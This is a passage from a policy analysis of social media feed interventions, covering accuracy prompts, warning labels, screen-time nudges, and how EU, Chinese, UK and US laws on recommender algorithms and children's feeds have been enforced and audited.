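Some tools try to change what people know or think about instead of how long they stay on a platform. The cheapest is an accuracy prompt, a short message asking people to consider whether a headline is true. Researchers usually judge prompts by sharing discernment, the gap between how willing people are to share true headlines and false ones. If people would share 30% of true headlines and 25% of false ones, a prompt that lowers the 25% to 23% widens the gap from 5 points to 7, even though people share no more true headlines than before.

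Prompts have a real but small effect. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, describes a meta-analysis in which prompts improved discernment overall but not in every study. The team that developed the prompts ran the meta-analysis on its own experiments, so it is not independent. Several prompts in quick succession seemed to work better than one. In a study across 16 countries, prompts helped in some countries but not in those where people were more inclined to believe misinformation. In a field study on Twitter, users shared better news sources after a prompt, but it is unclear how long this lasts.

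Results for teenagers are mixed. *Good news or bad news* tested a specific warning on high-school students, that positive stories are more likely to be false. The warning caused a relatively large drop in their willingness to share misinformation and a slight drop in their willingness to share true stories. In *Trust issues*, a general prompt made older adolescents more likely to share accurate websites and less likely to share inaccurate ones, but it did not change which sources they trusted. Both results suggest that prompts can make young people pause without making them better at judging sources. What people say they would share in a survey may also differ from what they share on a real app.

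Reducing false reshares may not change many opinions. In one of the Meta election trials, removing every reshared post had no detectable effect on users' attitudes, and a prompt removes only a small share of those posts.

Changing which accounts people follow seems even harder. It would matter more in the long run, since follows shape later feeds, as the X experiment by Gauthier and colleagues showed. In the field experiment *Follow Nudges without Budges* (2025), nudges aimed at followers of misinformation accounts did not change whom they followed.

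Warning labels and fact-checks reduce belief in false stories, but often only modestly, according to the research review in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025). Even after a good correction, people often keep reasoning from the original claim. A correction's effect depends on when it appears, how often it is repeated and how much else competes for the reader's attention.

Labels also affect posts that don't carry them. *The Implied Truth Effect*, a study cited in *Follow Nudges without Budges*, found that putting warnings on some false headlines made people rate the unlabelled ones as more accurate. This is a serious problem for feeds because platforms can check only a small share of posts. Prominent warnings can also make people too sceptical. *Evaluation Metrics for Misinformation Warning Interventions* (2025) cites a study by Wojcieszak and co-authors in which prominent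 interventions reduced false beliefs but increased scepticism. A regulator who measured only the reduction in false beliefs would miss both side effects.

These labels apply to single posts. Health warnings on a whole app, which some laws now require, are meant to change how long people use it, so results from headline labels are a poor guide to how well these warnings work.

### Explanations and media-literacy teaching

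Some platforms tell users why they are shown an item, for instance because they watched similar videos. There is little evidence that these explanations change behaviour. Jesse and Jannach catalogued 87 ways to nudge people, about half of which involve changing the information shown, and found that researchers had tried only a small share of these 87 in recommender systems.

Like other disclosures, an explanation works only if users act on it, and few use the ranking controls they already have. Even in the model by Banchio and colleagues, informed users improve the feed only because they are willing to switch to a rival.

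The 2020 trial suggests that lack of information is a minor cause of overuse. The researchers told participants how much time they had recently spent on the six apps and asked them to predict their future use. The control group still underestimated its future use, but only by about 6 minutes a day, or 4%, while self-control problems accounted for 31% of use. Most participants therefore knew their habits fairly well and kept them anyway, so a notice such as TikTok's weekly screen-time summary for teenagers gives people little information that would help them stop.

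Media-literacy teaching aims at a more general skill. Yang rated its effectiveness as medium, a rating that depends heavily on how quickly the lessons fade. One well-studied method is inoculation, which shows people a weak example of a misleading argument or warns them about the technique before they encounter it. Inoculation has protected people against later falsehoods, but *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* notes that the teacher has to anticipate the specific technique and that the protection often doesn't carry over to other topics.

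*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* examined how long the protection lasts. In its first experiment, people read a message preparing them for false claims about the scientific consensus on global warming, then saw a misleading petition either immediately, about 10 days later or about 30 days later. Some people received the message again after 10 days. Earlier work had found no significant fading after a week, though some researchers believe it can start within two weeks. The study concludes that reminders designed to refresh people's memory make the protection last longer. Schools would therefore have to repeat the lessons, adding to a cost that Yang already rated high.

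In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, conversations with an AI system made people less likely to believe false claims but did not lastingly improve their ability to tell true claims from false ones.

Courses about phone habits may work better than courses about false news, because students can practise what they learn every day. Allcott and colleagues cite a forthcoming experiment by Joshi, Kaur and Song in which digital wellness programmes for college students reduced behaviours associated with addiction. The students reported these behaviours themselves, and people who have just taken a course on phone use may be reluctant to admit that it didn't help.

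### Who designs the nudge

The economists who built the 2020 time limit did not sell advertising, whereas platforms earn money from the minutes that a good limit would remove. Testimony and internal documents suggest that this incentive affected the platforms' designs.

Volichenko told the California court that Instagram considered turning Take a Break on by default but rejected the idea because it expected the change to hurt its main business measures. He said managers feared having to explain a fall in use to their superiors. Meta had also considered hiding like counts after research linked getting fewer likes to worse mental health among some teenagers. US states alleged that Meta expected this to reduce its advertising revenue by 1% and then decided against hiding the counts by default, Platformer reported.

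Meta disputes the claim that it didn't try. Mosseri testified that the break reminders had helped, though much less than he had hoped, and that Meta had introduced many other tools. Under cross-examination, Volichenko agreed that even a tiny adoption rate meant hundreds of thousands of teenagers used the feature, and that Meta's announcement about it had been accurate. Meta made the reminders a default only after the states sued it in 2023. Fairplay's *Teen Accounts Broken Promises* (2025) argues that the company also wanted to reassure lawmakers that it did not need regulation.

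Kentucky's complaint describes a more explicit version of the same conflict at TikTok, where an executive allegedly approved the 60-minute prompt on condition that it had little effect on the company's core metrics. TikTok's measures of success included public trust gained through media coverage but not a fall in screen time, according to ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*. One project manager wrote that the goal was "not to reduce the time spent".

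A platform can end up with a weak nudge even without bad intentions. In the Chinese experiment, the company wanted to improve its image and encourage healthier habits, but its ranking model still caused the reminder to increase viewing. A company that tracks engagement closely will quickly notice a safety feature that reduces viewing time, but it has much less reason to investigate one that increases it.

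The Kentucky complaint also alleges that TikTok planned to "revisit the design" of its prompt if teenagers' use fell by more than 10%. The self-set limit in the 2020 trial cut use by 16%.

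## Mandates in operation: what laws on feeds require and what platforms did

No law required TikTok's screen-time prompt, so the company could plan to revisit it for working too well. A mandate removes that choice, provided that somebody checks whether the platform complies. Since 2022 the EU, China, the UK and several US states have adopted laws on feeds. Most of the evidence about these laws comes from platforms' announcements and regulators' accusations. Unlike the trials, a law usually applies to everybody at once, which leaves no unaffected group of users for comparison.

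### A feed without profiling, on request

Article 38 of the DSA requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender algorithm that works without profiling. The duty covers every ranked list, so a video app needs an alternative for its search results and live streams as well as its main feed. Under Article 27, a platform that offers several versions must let users switch between them directly from the screen where the ranked items appear. The law does not specify how the alternative should order items, and the platform can keep the profiled version as the default.

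The rule has applied to the first group of platforms, including Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, since late August 2023. Meta announced that European users could choose to see Stories and Reels only from accounts they follow, newest first, and could get search results based only on the words they typed. TikTok announced that people who turned off personalisation would see popular videos from their own area and from around the world.

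A Meta user who opts out therefore gets something close to the date-ordered feed in the 2020 election trial, and a TikTok user gets something close to the best-seller page in the Alibaba trial. Going by those trials, both will probably spend less time in the feed. The Meta user may see more posts from untrustworthy sources, and the TikTok user will see a much narrower range of material. These comparisons are rough because people who opt out are not a random sample of users.

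The DSA does not require platforms to publish how many people use the alternative feed, so the feed's total effect on exposure is hard to estimate. In the trial on X by Gauthier and colleagues, 24% of participants were already using the date-ordered feed, which X offered as a tab beside the algorithmic one. Only 1.8% of teenagers used Instagram's Take a Break, which they had to switch on. The share of people who use an alternative feed they have to find in a menu is probably closer to the lower figure.

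### Bits of Freedom v Meta

Take-up also depends on whether the app saves a user's choice of feed. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram did not. On 2 October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ruled that both apps breached the DSA by returning users to the profiled feed when they closed the app or moved to another part of it. The court used a fast procedure for urgent cases because the Netherlands had a parliamentary election on 29 October.

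The court gave Meta two weeks to make the apps keep a Dutch user's choice and to make the option easy to reach. It set a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay, up to €5 million. Meta said it would appeal, arguing that the European Commission and EU regulators should decide such questions, not the courts of individual member states.

A legal right to a non-profiled feed can lose most of its effect if the app does not save the user's choice. In a hypothetical example, every user opens the app ten times a day and 5% prefer the non-profiled feed. If the app saves their choice, 5% of all visits use that feed. If it does not, and they choose again on only one visit in ten, the share falls to 0.5%. To use the feed on every visit, each of them would have to select it 3,650 times a year.

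Compliance with this kind of rule is easy to check. Anyone can choose the date-ordered feed, close and reopen the app, and see which feed appears. The court did not need Meta's weights or its users' data. But the ruling came 25 months after the duty began, and only because a private group brought the case. The maximum penalty equalled roughly twenty minutes of Meta's 2024 revenue, while a fine under the DSA can reach 6% of annual revenue.

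### China's off switch

China's rules on recommender algorithms, in force since 1 March 2022, go further on paper than the EU's Article 38. Under Article 17 of the Chinese rules, a provider must offer either an option that does not target the user's personal characteristics or a convenient way to turn recommendations off. If the user turns them off, the provider must stop recommending at once. The provider must also let users choose or delete the labels about them that it uses for recommendations. These duties apply to providers of any size, whereas Article 38 covers only the largest.

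The penalties are much weaker. A provider that ignores the rule faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (up to about $14,000). The authorities can also order it to suspend updates to its service, though, which would cost a large platform far more.

The Alibaba trial, in which sales fell by 81% when the home page stopped using personal data, gives a rough idea of what an off switch could cost a shop. If 2% of customers used the switch and reacted in the same way, sales would fall by about 1.6%. If 30% did, sales would fall by about a quarter. A shop can absorb the loss if few people find the switch, so it has a strong reason to keep the switch hard to find. The EU's rule for large platforms creates the same incentive, which is why the position of the option on the screen mattered as much in the Dutch dispute as whether the option existed.

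### The duty to assess and reduce risk

Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA require very large platforms to manage risks rather than offer a particular feed. At least once a year, a platform must assess how its service, including its recommender algorithm, could contribute to harms such as damage to minors' wellbeing. It must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. The European Commission checks the assessment and the measures. If it suspects a breach, it opens formal proceedings, asks for documents and data, and may issue a preliminary finding, a provisional charge that the platform can answer before any final decision.

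TikTok is the main test of these articles. The Commission opened proceedings against it on 19 February 2024, according to *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breaches*, a note by the law firm Slaughter and May. The issues under investigation included addictive design, the "rabbit hole" effect of TikTok's recommender algorithm and children who misstate their age.

The first charge about the feed came on 6 February 2026, in the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026). The charge concerns infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender algorithm. The Commission provisionally concluded that TikTok had not properly assessed how these features could harm users and had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often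 people open it.

The Commission also judged TikTok's existing remedies inadequate because users can easily dismiss the screen-time tools and parental controls require time and skills from parents. This is consistent with figures in Kentucky's lawsuit, where a 60-minute prompt cut teenagers' use by 1.5 minutes a day. The Commission wants TikTok to change the app's basic design, for instance by disabling infinite scroll over time, introducing effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and adapting the recommender algorithm.

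TikTok called the Digital Services Act findings on its addictive design "categorically false" and prepared to contest them (Daher, 2026, *TikTok to challenge “categorically false” DSA addictive design findings*).

The second charge came on 24 July 2026 and concerned minors' accounts. Minors can make their accounts public, and TikTok may then recommend videos by 16- and 17-year-olds to any other user through For You, its main feed, according to *European Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026), a notice from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC). The charge is about whose videos TikTok can recommend, not how it ranks them, so TikTok could comply by removing those videos from the pool of candidates.

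### The "rabbit hole" findings

The third charge, of 6 November 2026, deals with the ranking itself. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a loop in which the feed recommends more videos of one type as a user interacts more with that type. This may be harmless for cooking videos, but the Commission is concerned about people, especially minors and vulnerable adults, who see an endless run of videos about sadness, isolation or body image.

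The Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to users' explicit preferences, stop relying on viewing time to choose videos, and make user controls easier to reach (Chan 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). TikTok has already added measures such as a "not interested" button, but the Commission considers them ineffective at reducing how often the feed recommends harmful videos. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives people direct control over what they see.

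An example with invented numbers shows what the change in weights could do. Suppose TikTok scores each video by adding two numbers, the share of it that the user will probably watch and a stated-preference term that is 1 if the video matches a topic the user has chosen and 0 if it does not. The predicted share is 90% for a video about loneliness and 50% for a cooking video.

| Weights and user | Loneliness video | Cooking video |
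|---|---|---|
| Viewing 1.0, stated preference 0.2; user chose cooking | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Viewing 0.2, stated preference 1.0; user chose cooking | 0.18 | 1.10 |
| Viewing 0.2, stated preference 1.0; user chose nothing | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Viewing 0, stated preference 1.0; user chose nothing | 0 | 0 |

Swapping the weights puts cooking first for the user who asked for it. For someone who never stated a preference, the loneliness video still ranks first, because viewing time is the only information left in the formula. Removing viewing time breaks the loop, but TikTok then can't tell the videos apart and would need another rule, such as overall popularity.

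The result therefore depends on how many people say what they want, and so far few do. TikTok could ask every user, but new users can name interests such as football or cooking more easily than they can predict which videos will upset them in six months.

The Commission has not fully settled what counts as a preference either. Its executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, complained that the algorithm shows users more of the same every time they scroll or like a video. Liking a video seems closer to stating a preference than pausing on it for a few seconds. But if TikTok replaced viewing time with likes, it could claim to follow explicit preferences and still lead users into rabbit holes, although more slowly, because people like far fewer videos than they watch.

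### What the Commission has to show

The Commission only has to show that TikTok assessed a foreseeable risk badly or chose weak measures against it, not that the feed made anybody ill. Showing this is much easier than applying a harm tax, which would require counting harmful minutes. The standard also suits a field where researchers disagree about the size of the harm, because a platform can be at fault for failing to assess the risk.

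The lower standard is harder to enforce. TikTok can dispute what counts as "reasonable, proportionate and effective", and the European Commission has to show why each existing tool falls short, which it cannot do just by opening the app. For the February findings, the Commission analysed TikTok's risk assessment reports, internal data and documents, and responses to several requests for information. It also reviewed the research literature and interviewed experts, including specialists in behavioural addiction.

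Every one of these duties had applied since late August 2023, so the time each case took is easy to compare.

| Case | What has happened | Date | Months since the duty began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, remembering the choice of feed | Dutch court order | 2 October 2025 | 25 |
| TikTok, addictive design | Preliminary finding | 6 February 2026 | 29 |
| TikTok, minors' accounts | Preliminary finding | 24 July 2026 | 35 |
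| Facebook and Instagram, addictive design | Preliminary findings | July 2026 | 35 |
| TikTok, rabbit holes | Preliminary finding | 6 November 2026 | 38 |

Days after the July findings against Meta, an expert panel recommended that platforms have to prove their services safe before offering them to children, according to Tech Policy Press' *Europe Wants Platforms to Prove They Are Safe for Children*.

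Only the Dutch case has led to an order to change anything. The findings in the other cases are provisional, so the time from duty to final decision will be longer than the table shows. TikTok can still reply to the rabbit-hole charge, which came 38 months after the duty began, and the final decision could include a fine of up to 6% of its annual revenue, as Chan reported.

The Commission can move much faster when a platform concedes. In April 2024 it opened a separate case about TikTok Lite, a version of the app that gave users in France and Spain points for watching videos. TikTok suspended the scheme within days and promised to keep it out of the EU. The Commission made that promise binding in August, 105 days after opening the case. The scheme was new and ran in only two countries, so TikTok lost little by dropping it. Infinite scroll and viewing-time predictions, by contrast, are central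 to how the main app earns money.

A long investigation also gives the platform time to replace the system being examined. The Commission opened its case against X in December 2023, and in January 2026 it had to extend the part about X's recommender algorithm to cover its switch to a system based on the company's AI model, Grok. Evidence about the old system may reveal little about the new one.

TikTok Lite is the clearest example so far of a DSA risk case changing a product. The case led to the removal of a reward for watching videos but did not change the order in which they appear. TikTok also announced a "not interested" button and screen-time tools, but the Commission disputes that they work. Neither TikTok nor the Commission has published measurements showing a fall in harmful recommendations.

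### Laws on children's feeds

For children, several legislatures have written the required changes to feeds into law instead of relying on risk assessments. Some laws restrict the data used to build the feed, some the hours a child can spend on it, and some the posts it contains.

California and New York restrict the data that platforms can use to build feeds for minors. California's SB 976, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2024, bars platforms from giving minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. It defines such a feed, with some exceptions, as one that selects or orders users' posts based on information about the user or the user's device. A feed of accounts that the child has chosen to follow can still be allowed. New York's SAFE for Kids Act, from June 2024, takes nearly the same approach and also bars notifications about such feeds between midnight and 6 a.m.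 without a parent's consent.

In effect, both laws make a non-profiled feed the default for minors and leave it to the parent to change that. They are stronger than Article 38 because the child does not have to find a setting. Unlike harm taxes or demoting hostile posts, they also don't require officials to decide which posts are bad.

The drawback is that the feed can no longer use what the platform knows about a child, either to pick videos the child enjoys or to hold back ones the child should not see. Platforms can still remove or demote harmful posts for all minors, but they can't use a child's history to notice that the child is looking at too many diet videos.

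California also limits minors to one hour a day on addictive feeds by default, though a parent can change the limit. Virginia's law, due to take effect on 1 January 2026, limits under-16s to one hour a day of total use on each social media app unless a parent sets a different limit.

The effect of these laws depends mostly on what counts as a limit. TikTok's dismissible prompt was also set at 60 minutes and barely changed teenagers' use, so a state that accepted such a prompt as compliance would see almost no reduction in use. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include the large platforms, has sued over both laws.

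The UK restricts which posts feeds can show children. Under the Online Safety Act of 2023, the regulator Ofcom wrote codes of practice for protecting children, which came into force on 25 July 2025. They require services with a recommender algorithm and a medium or high risk of harmful content to keep pornography and posts that encourage suicide, self-harm or eating disorders out of children's feeds. These services must also make some other harmful material, such as violent posts, less prominent, and give children a direct way to indicate that they do not want more of something. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide revenue.

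| Law | Who it covers | What the platform must change | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 976 | Under-18s | No profiled feed; one hour a day by default | Parent |
| New York SAFE for Kids Act | Under-18s | No profiled feed | Parent |
| Virginia time limit | Under-16s | One hour a day on each app by default | Parent |
| UK children's codes | Under-18s | Harmful posts removed from the feed or made less prominent | Nobody |

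Of the four approaches, the UK's targets the harm most directly but is the hardest to check. An inspector can see whether a child's account has a personalised feed, but to check whether a filter catches posts about self-harm, they have to collect a large sample of what children see, decide which posts break the rule, and estimate how many the filter missed. A filter that misses one post in twenty may look excellent in a sample and still let through many posts to a child whose history leads the algorithm to recommend them.

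These laws also take far longer to put into effect than to pass. New York's attorney general published draft rules in September 2025, 15 months after the governor signed the Act. The restrictions begin 180 days after the final rules, so they will start at least 21 months after the signing. The UK took 21 months from passing its Act to enforcing the children's codes. In California, platforms initially had to act only where they actually knew that a user was a minor, and under the law they had until 1 January 2027 to start working out users' ages.

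California's SB 976 could have produced the take-up figures that the EU lacks. It required platforms to publish each year how many minors used the service, how many had a parent's consent to a profiled feed, and how many had the protective settings on. A federal judge blocked that part of the law on 31 December 2024, the day before the law was due to take effect. Without such figures, the public cannot tell whether most parents keep the default or soon consent to a profiled feed.

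All four laws also depend on the platform knowing who is a child. Australia has the most direct experience of this, although its law bans accounts for under-16s rather than regulating feeds. According to The Parliament Magazine's *Europe's plan to protect kids online goes beyond an age ban*, a 2026 study found that as many as 85% of young people there have been able to get round the ban. A child who passes as an adult gets the adult feed without the protections. LaCasse's *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act* notes that the UK has also announced a social media ban for under-16s. Its rules on children's feeds may therefore soon matter mainly for 16- and 17-year-olds and for children who evade the ban.

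### From guidelines to the KIDS Act

Article 28 of the EU's DSA already requires every platform except the smallest to give minors a high level of privacy, safety and security. That standard is very broad, and in July 2025 the Commission published more than 60 pages of guidelines to explain it (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*). According to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*, the guidelines advise platforms to base recommendations more on what children explicitly ask for than on how they behave, and to turn off autoplay, push notifications, read receipts and "streaks" by default. They are not binding, so a platform can argue that it meets Article 28 in another way.

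On 17 September 2026 the Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act (Keeping Internet Digital Spaces Accountable and Trustworthy), which would make much of this compulsory. The European Parliament and the member states must still agree to it. The KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, according to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026).

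Article 9 of the proposal would bar social media and video-sharing platforms from encouraging compulsive or excessive use by minors, whether intentionally or as a likely effect. Its examples include autoplay, endless feeds without meaningful breaks, notifications that pull children back, rewards for posting or livestreaming, and penalties for not returning regularly.

Article 10 covers the ranking. Rijo (2026), in *EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts*, sets out its four main duties for the feeds of under-18s:

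- Stated preferences must get priority and the primary weight.
- Recommendations driven by implicit signals from the minor's behaviour, such as how long they watched a video, must be off by default.
- The platform must not use personal data from outside the service.
- The feed must not suggest posts that put a minor's privacy, safety or security at risk, including posts that become risky through repetition.

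Platforms would also have to judge their recommender algorithms by measures of quality, safety and mental health. This second duty is close to what the Commission wants from TikTok under the DSA, but the law would impose it directly, and the Commission would not need to prove that viewing time creates a risk.

The ban on implicit signals would be easier to check than the "primary weight" duty because it can be tested from outside. "Primary weight" has little meaning unless the regulator can see the weights and knows how large each prediction usually is, and X's published code showed how much a platform can leave out. To test the ban, an auditor could set up pairs of accounts with the same stated interests, let one account linger on videos about dieting and the other on videos about football, and compare their feeds. If the feeds differ by more than chance would explain, the platform is using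 viewing time. Cen and Shah proposed this kind of paired test.

### Age limits in the KIDS Act

The proposal would also bar under-15s from opening their own accounts on services that pose a risk to them. According to Dreyer's *Der geplante EU KIDS Act* ("The planned EU KIDS Act"), parents could set up a limited account for a child of 13 or 14, with a maximum of one hour a day that they could shorten but not extend. Children aged 3 to 12 could use only video services designed for them, through a parent's account, with recommendations switched off.

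A service counts as risky if it has any one of five features: livestreaming to an open audience, contact with strangers, a recommender algorithm based on profiling, recommendations from outside the user's own connections, or an interface that encourages endless use. Every large platform has at least one of them. A platform could avoid the age limit by dropping all five, which would leave a date-ordered feed of friends' posts without autoplay, but the losses in the date-order trials suggest that few will do so.

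The one-hour limit applies to each service separately. This fits Ichihashi and Kim's model, in which a limit on each platform removes the incentive for addictive features more reliably than a limit on total time. But separate limits do little to reduce total screen time, since a child with accounts on four services could still spend four hours a day.

The rule on users of unknown age may be the most far-reaching. Galissaire notes that the design duties apply unless the platform has established that a user is over 18. An adult whose age the platform can't confirm would therefore get the minors' version of the feed. The EU has roughly 80 million under-18s and 370 million adults. If both groups used the apps at equal rates and platforms failed to confirm the age of more than about one adult in five, the rule would change the feeds of more adults than minors.

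Checking ages would be a large job. Within six months of the law's start, platforms would have to find out which existing account holders are under 15 and disable their accounts, along with any account whose holder's age they can't establish. They could skip the check only where they are already highly confident of the holder's age, for instance because the account has existed long enough or has a credit card attached. The limit applies to accounts, so a 12-year-old could still watch YouTube without logging in, protected only by the design rules. The proposal excludes messaging services, although Dreyer points out that much of the risk from strangers arises there.

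The Commission has tried to shorten the time between a duty taking effect and a decision on whether a platform has complied. The proposal puts the burden of proof on platforms, and large ones would have to file audited compliance plans with a 30-day deadline, according to Rijo. If that works, the regulator would start with the platform's own evidence instead of spending two years collecting it. But the Act creates no new regulator, so national authorities and the Commission would enforce it through the DSA's existing enforcement system, which took 38 months to reach a preliminary finding on TikTok's feed.

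### The off switch in the Digital Fairness Act

The Digital Fairness Act, proposed in November 2026, would also cover adults, since its Article 17 would require an off switch for addictive features. Autoplay would be off by default for a 17-year-old under the KIDS Act, but an adult would have to find the switch to turn it off.

Domínguez de Olazábal compares this to cookie banners. Websites made refusing cookies tiresome, users grew annoyed, and critics then blamed the privacy rules. She expects confusing switches to produce the same frustration and pressure to weaken the law.

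The proposal offers some protection against this by banning ten deceptive designs outright, including repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision and needlessly complicated ways of refusing. A separate article prohibits any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the digital chapter, according to Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. An autoplay setting that quietly reset itself to the default, as Meta's choice of feed did, would probably break that rule. A setting that worked properly but sat three menus deep might be legal unless a regulator could show that it was needlessly complicated.

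The proposal also treats the decision to keep using a service as a commercial decision, even if the user buys nothing. Consumer law protects commercial decisions, so a regulator would not need to point to a purchase to object to a design that distorts a user's decision to keep scrolling.

It is unclear whether an off switch would protect a platform from these broader rules. Some addictive features might already be unlawful as manipulative design or as unfair commercial practices. Domínguez de Olazábal argues that the text should say that companies can't use the switch as a defence. If they could, the Act might leave some users with less protection than a strict reading of existing law gives them.

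Checking the switch would be simple, like checking whether an app remembers a user's choice of feed. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Commission could investigate widespread infringements and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, the same ceiling as under the DSA. National consumer authorities would still handle smaller cases, while the DSA and the KIDS Act have their own enforcers. One autoplay feature could fall under all three laws, so the authorities would have to agree on who acts.

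The DSA took 23 months from proposal to entry into force. At the same pace, the Digital Fairness Act would enter into force in October 2028 and apply from October 2029. If the first preliminary finding then took as long as the first one on TikTok's addictive design, it would come in early 2032.

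## Disclosure in operation: notices, registers, reports and data access

The DSA makes platforms disclose many things, but they do not have to publish how many people use their non-profiled feeds. For disclosure to work, a platform has to publish something accurate, and somebody has to read it, understand it and act in a way that gives the platform a reason to change.

How well disclosure works depends on its audience. Leerssen's *The Soap Box as a Black Box* (2020) sorts European disclosure rules into notices for users, audits for governments, and data for selected researchers and civil society groups. It argues that data should also be open to everybody, because a few approved insiders can't examine much and may not be fully independent. A notice to users needs a very large readership, while a report to a regulator can work with a single competent reader. If 5% of users read a notice, half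 of those understand it and a fifth of those change a setting, it affects one user in 200.

### What platforms tell their users

Article 27 of the DSA requires all but the smallest platforms to state the main parameters of their recommender algorithms in their terms and conditions. Platforms must use plain language, explain the parameters' relative importance, and list users' options for changing them.

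The Commission's 2020 consultation ahead of the DSA asked whether people could find out why a platform had recommended something to them. In *Mysterious and Manipulative Black Boxes*, Ruohonen (2023) counted 583 replies saying that the information was insufficient and 58 saying that it was at least partly sufficient. People who had looked for an explanation often found it too vague or too hard to understand. The respondents chose to take part, so they were probably more critical than the average user.

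The notices that platforms have published since then are longer but not much clearer. Fabbri (2026), in *User Empowerment in the Digital Services Act*, compared the documents of Instagram, TikTok and YouTube with what their apps offer. Instagram lists 442 signals across ten recommender algorithms, which would take a user 37 minutes to read at five seconds each. Instagram does not give the signals' weights, so a user who read the whole list would still not know whether viewing time counts for more than a like, or why one post ranks above another.

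Some notices were also incomplete or wrong. Fabbri found that the relevant notice omitted an Instagram setting for the amount of political content, and that a Facebook page on notifications was blank until an update in March 2025. TikTok labels some videos with a reason for the recommendation. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) reports that TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything.

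Verfassungsblog's *Action Recommended* (2023) predicted some of this before the rules applied. It noted that the DSA does not define "main parameters" and cited user research in which people preferred visual, interactive explanations connected to a control. Terms and conditions can offer very little of that. As a better example, it cited the German broadcaster ZDF, which publishes formal definitions of the measures behind its streaming recommendations.

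A user who reads and understands the notice still needs a control that works. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) reports complaints from TikTok users that the "Not Interested" button does not stop similar videos from appearing, and the Commission made much the same point in its November 2026 charge against TikTok. No published figures show that anyone has changed their feed because of an Article 27 notice.

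### Warning labels in US states

Several US states require prominent notices on social media. Minnesota's law, signed in June 2025, takes effect on 1 July 2026 and requires platforms to show a mental health warning each time a user opens the service. The warning must include a crisis line and stay on the screen until the user leaves or acknowledges the risk. California's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers only minors. They will see a label once a day and, after three hours of use, a longer one that they can't dismiss for 30 seconds. In November 2025, a federal judge blocked a Colorado law requiring pop-up notices for minors, two months before it was due to take effect.

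These laws make sure that the notice reaches users, but the label contains no information about ranking, so users can act on it only by leaving the app. Someone who opens such apps ten times a day and takes two seconds to dismiss each warning loses 20 seconds a day. The label saves time overall if it cuts use by more than that, and even TikTok's weak 60-minute prompt cut teenagers' use by 90 seconds. But people who see the same warning ten times a day may soon stop noticing it.

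### China's algorithm register

China's rules of March 2022 require companies to file their recommender algorithms with the state if their services can shape public opinion or mobilise people, which includes all the large feeds. Within ten working days of starting the service, the provider must submit the algorithm's name, type and field of use, a self-assessment of its risks, and a text for publication.

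The Cyberspace Administration of China published its first list in August 2022, with 30 algorithms from companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The public entries name the product and describe in a few sentences what the algorithm does and what types of data it uses. They do not include weights or test results, and the authorities do not publish the self-assessments.

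The public therefore learns less from the register than from Instagram's list of signals. The register may be much more useful to the regulator, which learns who runs which algorithm and whom to contact. Outsiders cannot check whether the filings are accurate or whether any has led the authorities to order a change in ranking.

### Audits that reach opposite conclusions

The EU also collects reports, but it publishes large parts of them. Besides assessing their own risks, the largest platforms must pay an independent firm each year to audit their compliance with the DSA. The first audits, from late 2024, cover August 2023 to June 2024. EY audited Facebook, Instagram and YouTube, and KPMG audited TikTok. For the two articles on user information and non-profiled feeds, the table shows what Fabbri found in three of the audit reports.

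| Platform | Auditor | What the platform disclosed | Article 27 | Article 38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | EY | 442 signals, 55 controls | Pass | Pass |
| YouTube | EY | A list of broad parameters, grouped into 12 areas | Pass | Pass |
| TikTok | KPMG | 170 signals, 22 controls | Fail on two of three paragraphs | Fail |

Fabbri thinks the controls on the three platforms differ only slightly, so the results mostly reflect how the auditors read the law. KPMG decided that a keyword filter, a language setting or a non-profiled feed does not count as an option to influence the main parameters. A filter, for example, removes videos from the pool but does not change how the algorithm weighs viewing time. EY accepted similar controls. TikTok failed on Article 38 for a narrower reason, because its Stories had no non-profiled version for part of the period.

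Solarova and colleagues found equally large differences in method. EY wrote that it had compared YouTube's recommendations before and after changing the settings, but did not report how much the recommendations changed. KPMG said it could not get enough evidence that TikTok's options had worked throughout the period. In their reading, the auditor that acknowledged such limits reached a negative conclusion, while positive conclusions accompanied claims without published evidence. This pattern rests on a single failed platform, and they could read only the public versions of the reports.

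EY's nearly identical audit reports on Facebook and Instagram found the choice of feed "directly and easily accessible". The Amsterdam court later found the opposite in a lawsuit against Meta. Meta may have changed the apps after the audit period, but the ruling still suggests that passing an audit is weak evidence of compliance.

Part of the reason is that the auditors work to a standard from the accounting profession. They check that a control exists and works on the day they look at it. This suits a company's ledger, where a control that works today will normally work next month, but a recommender algorithm keeps learning from new data, so its controls may stop working. The law gave the auditors little other guidance. Meßmer and Degeling (2023) had warned in *Auditing Recommender Systems*, before the first audits, that the DSA lacked concrete audit guidelines.

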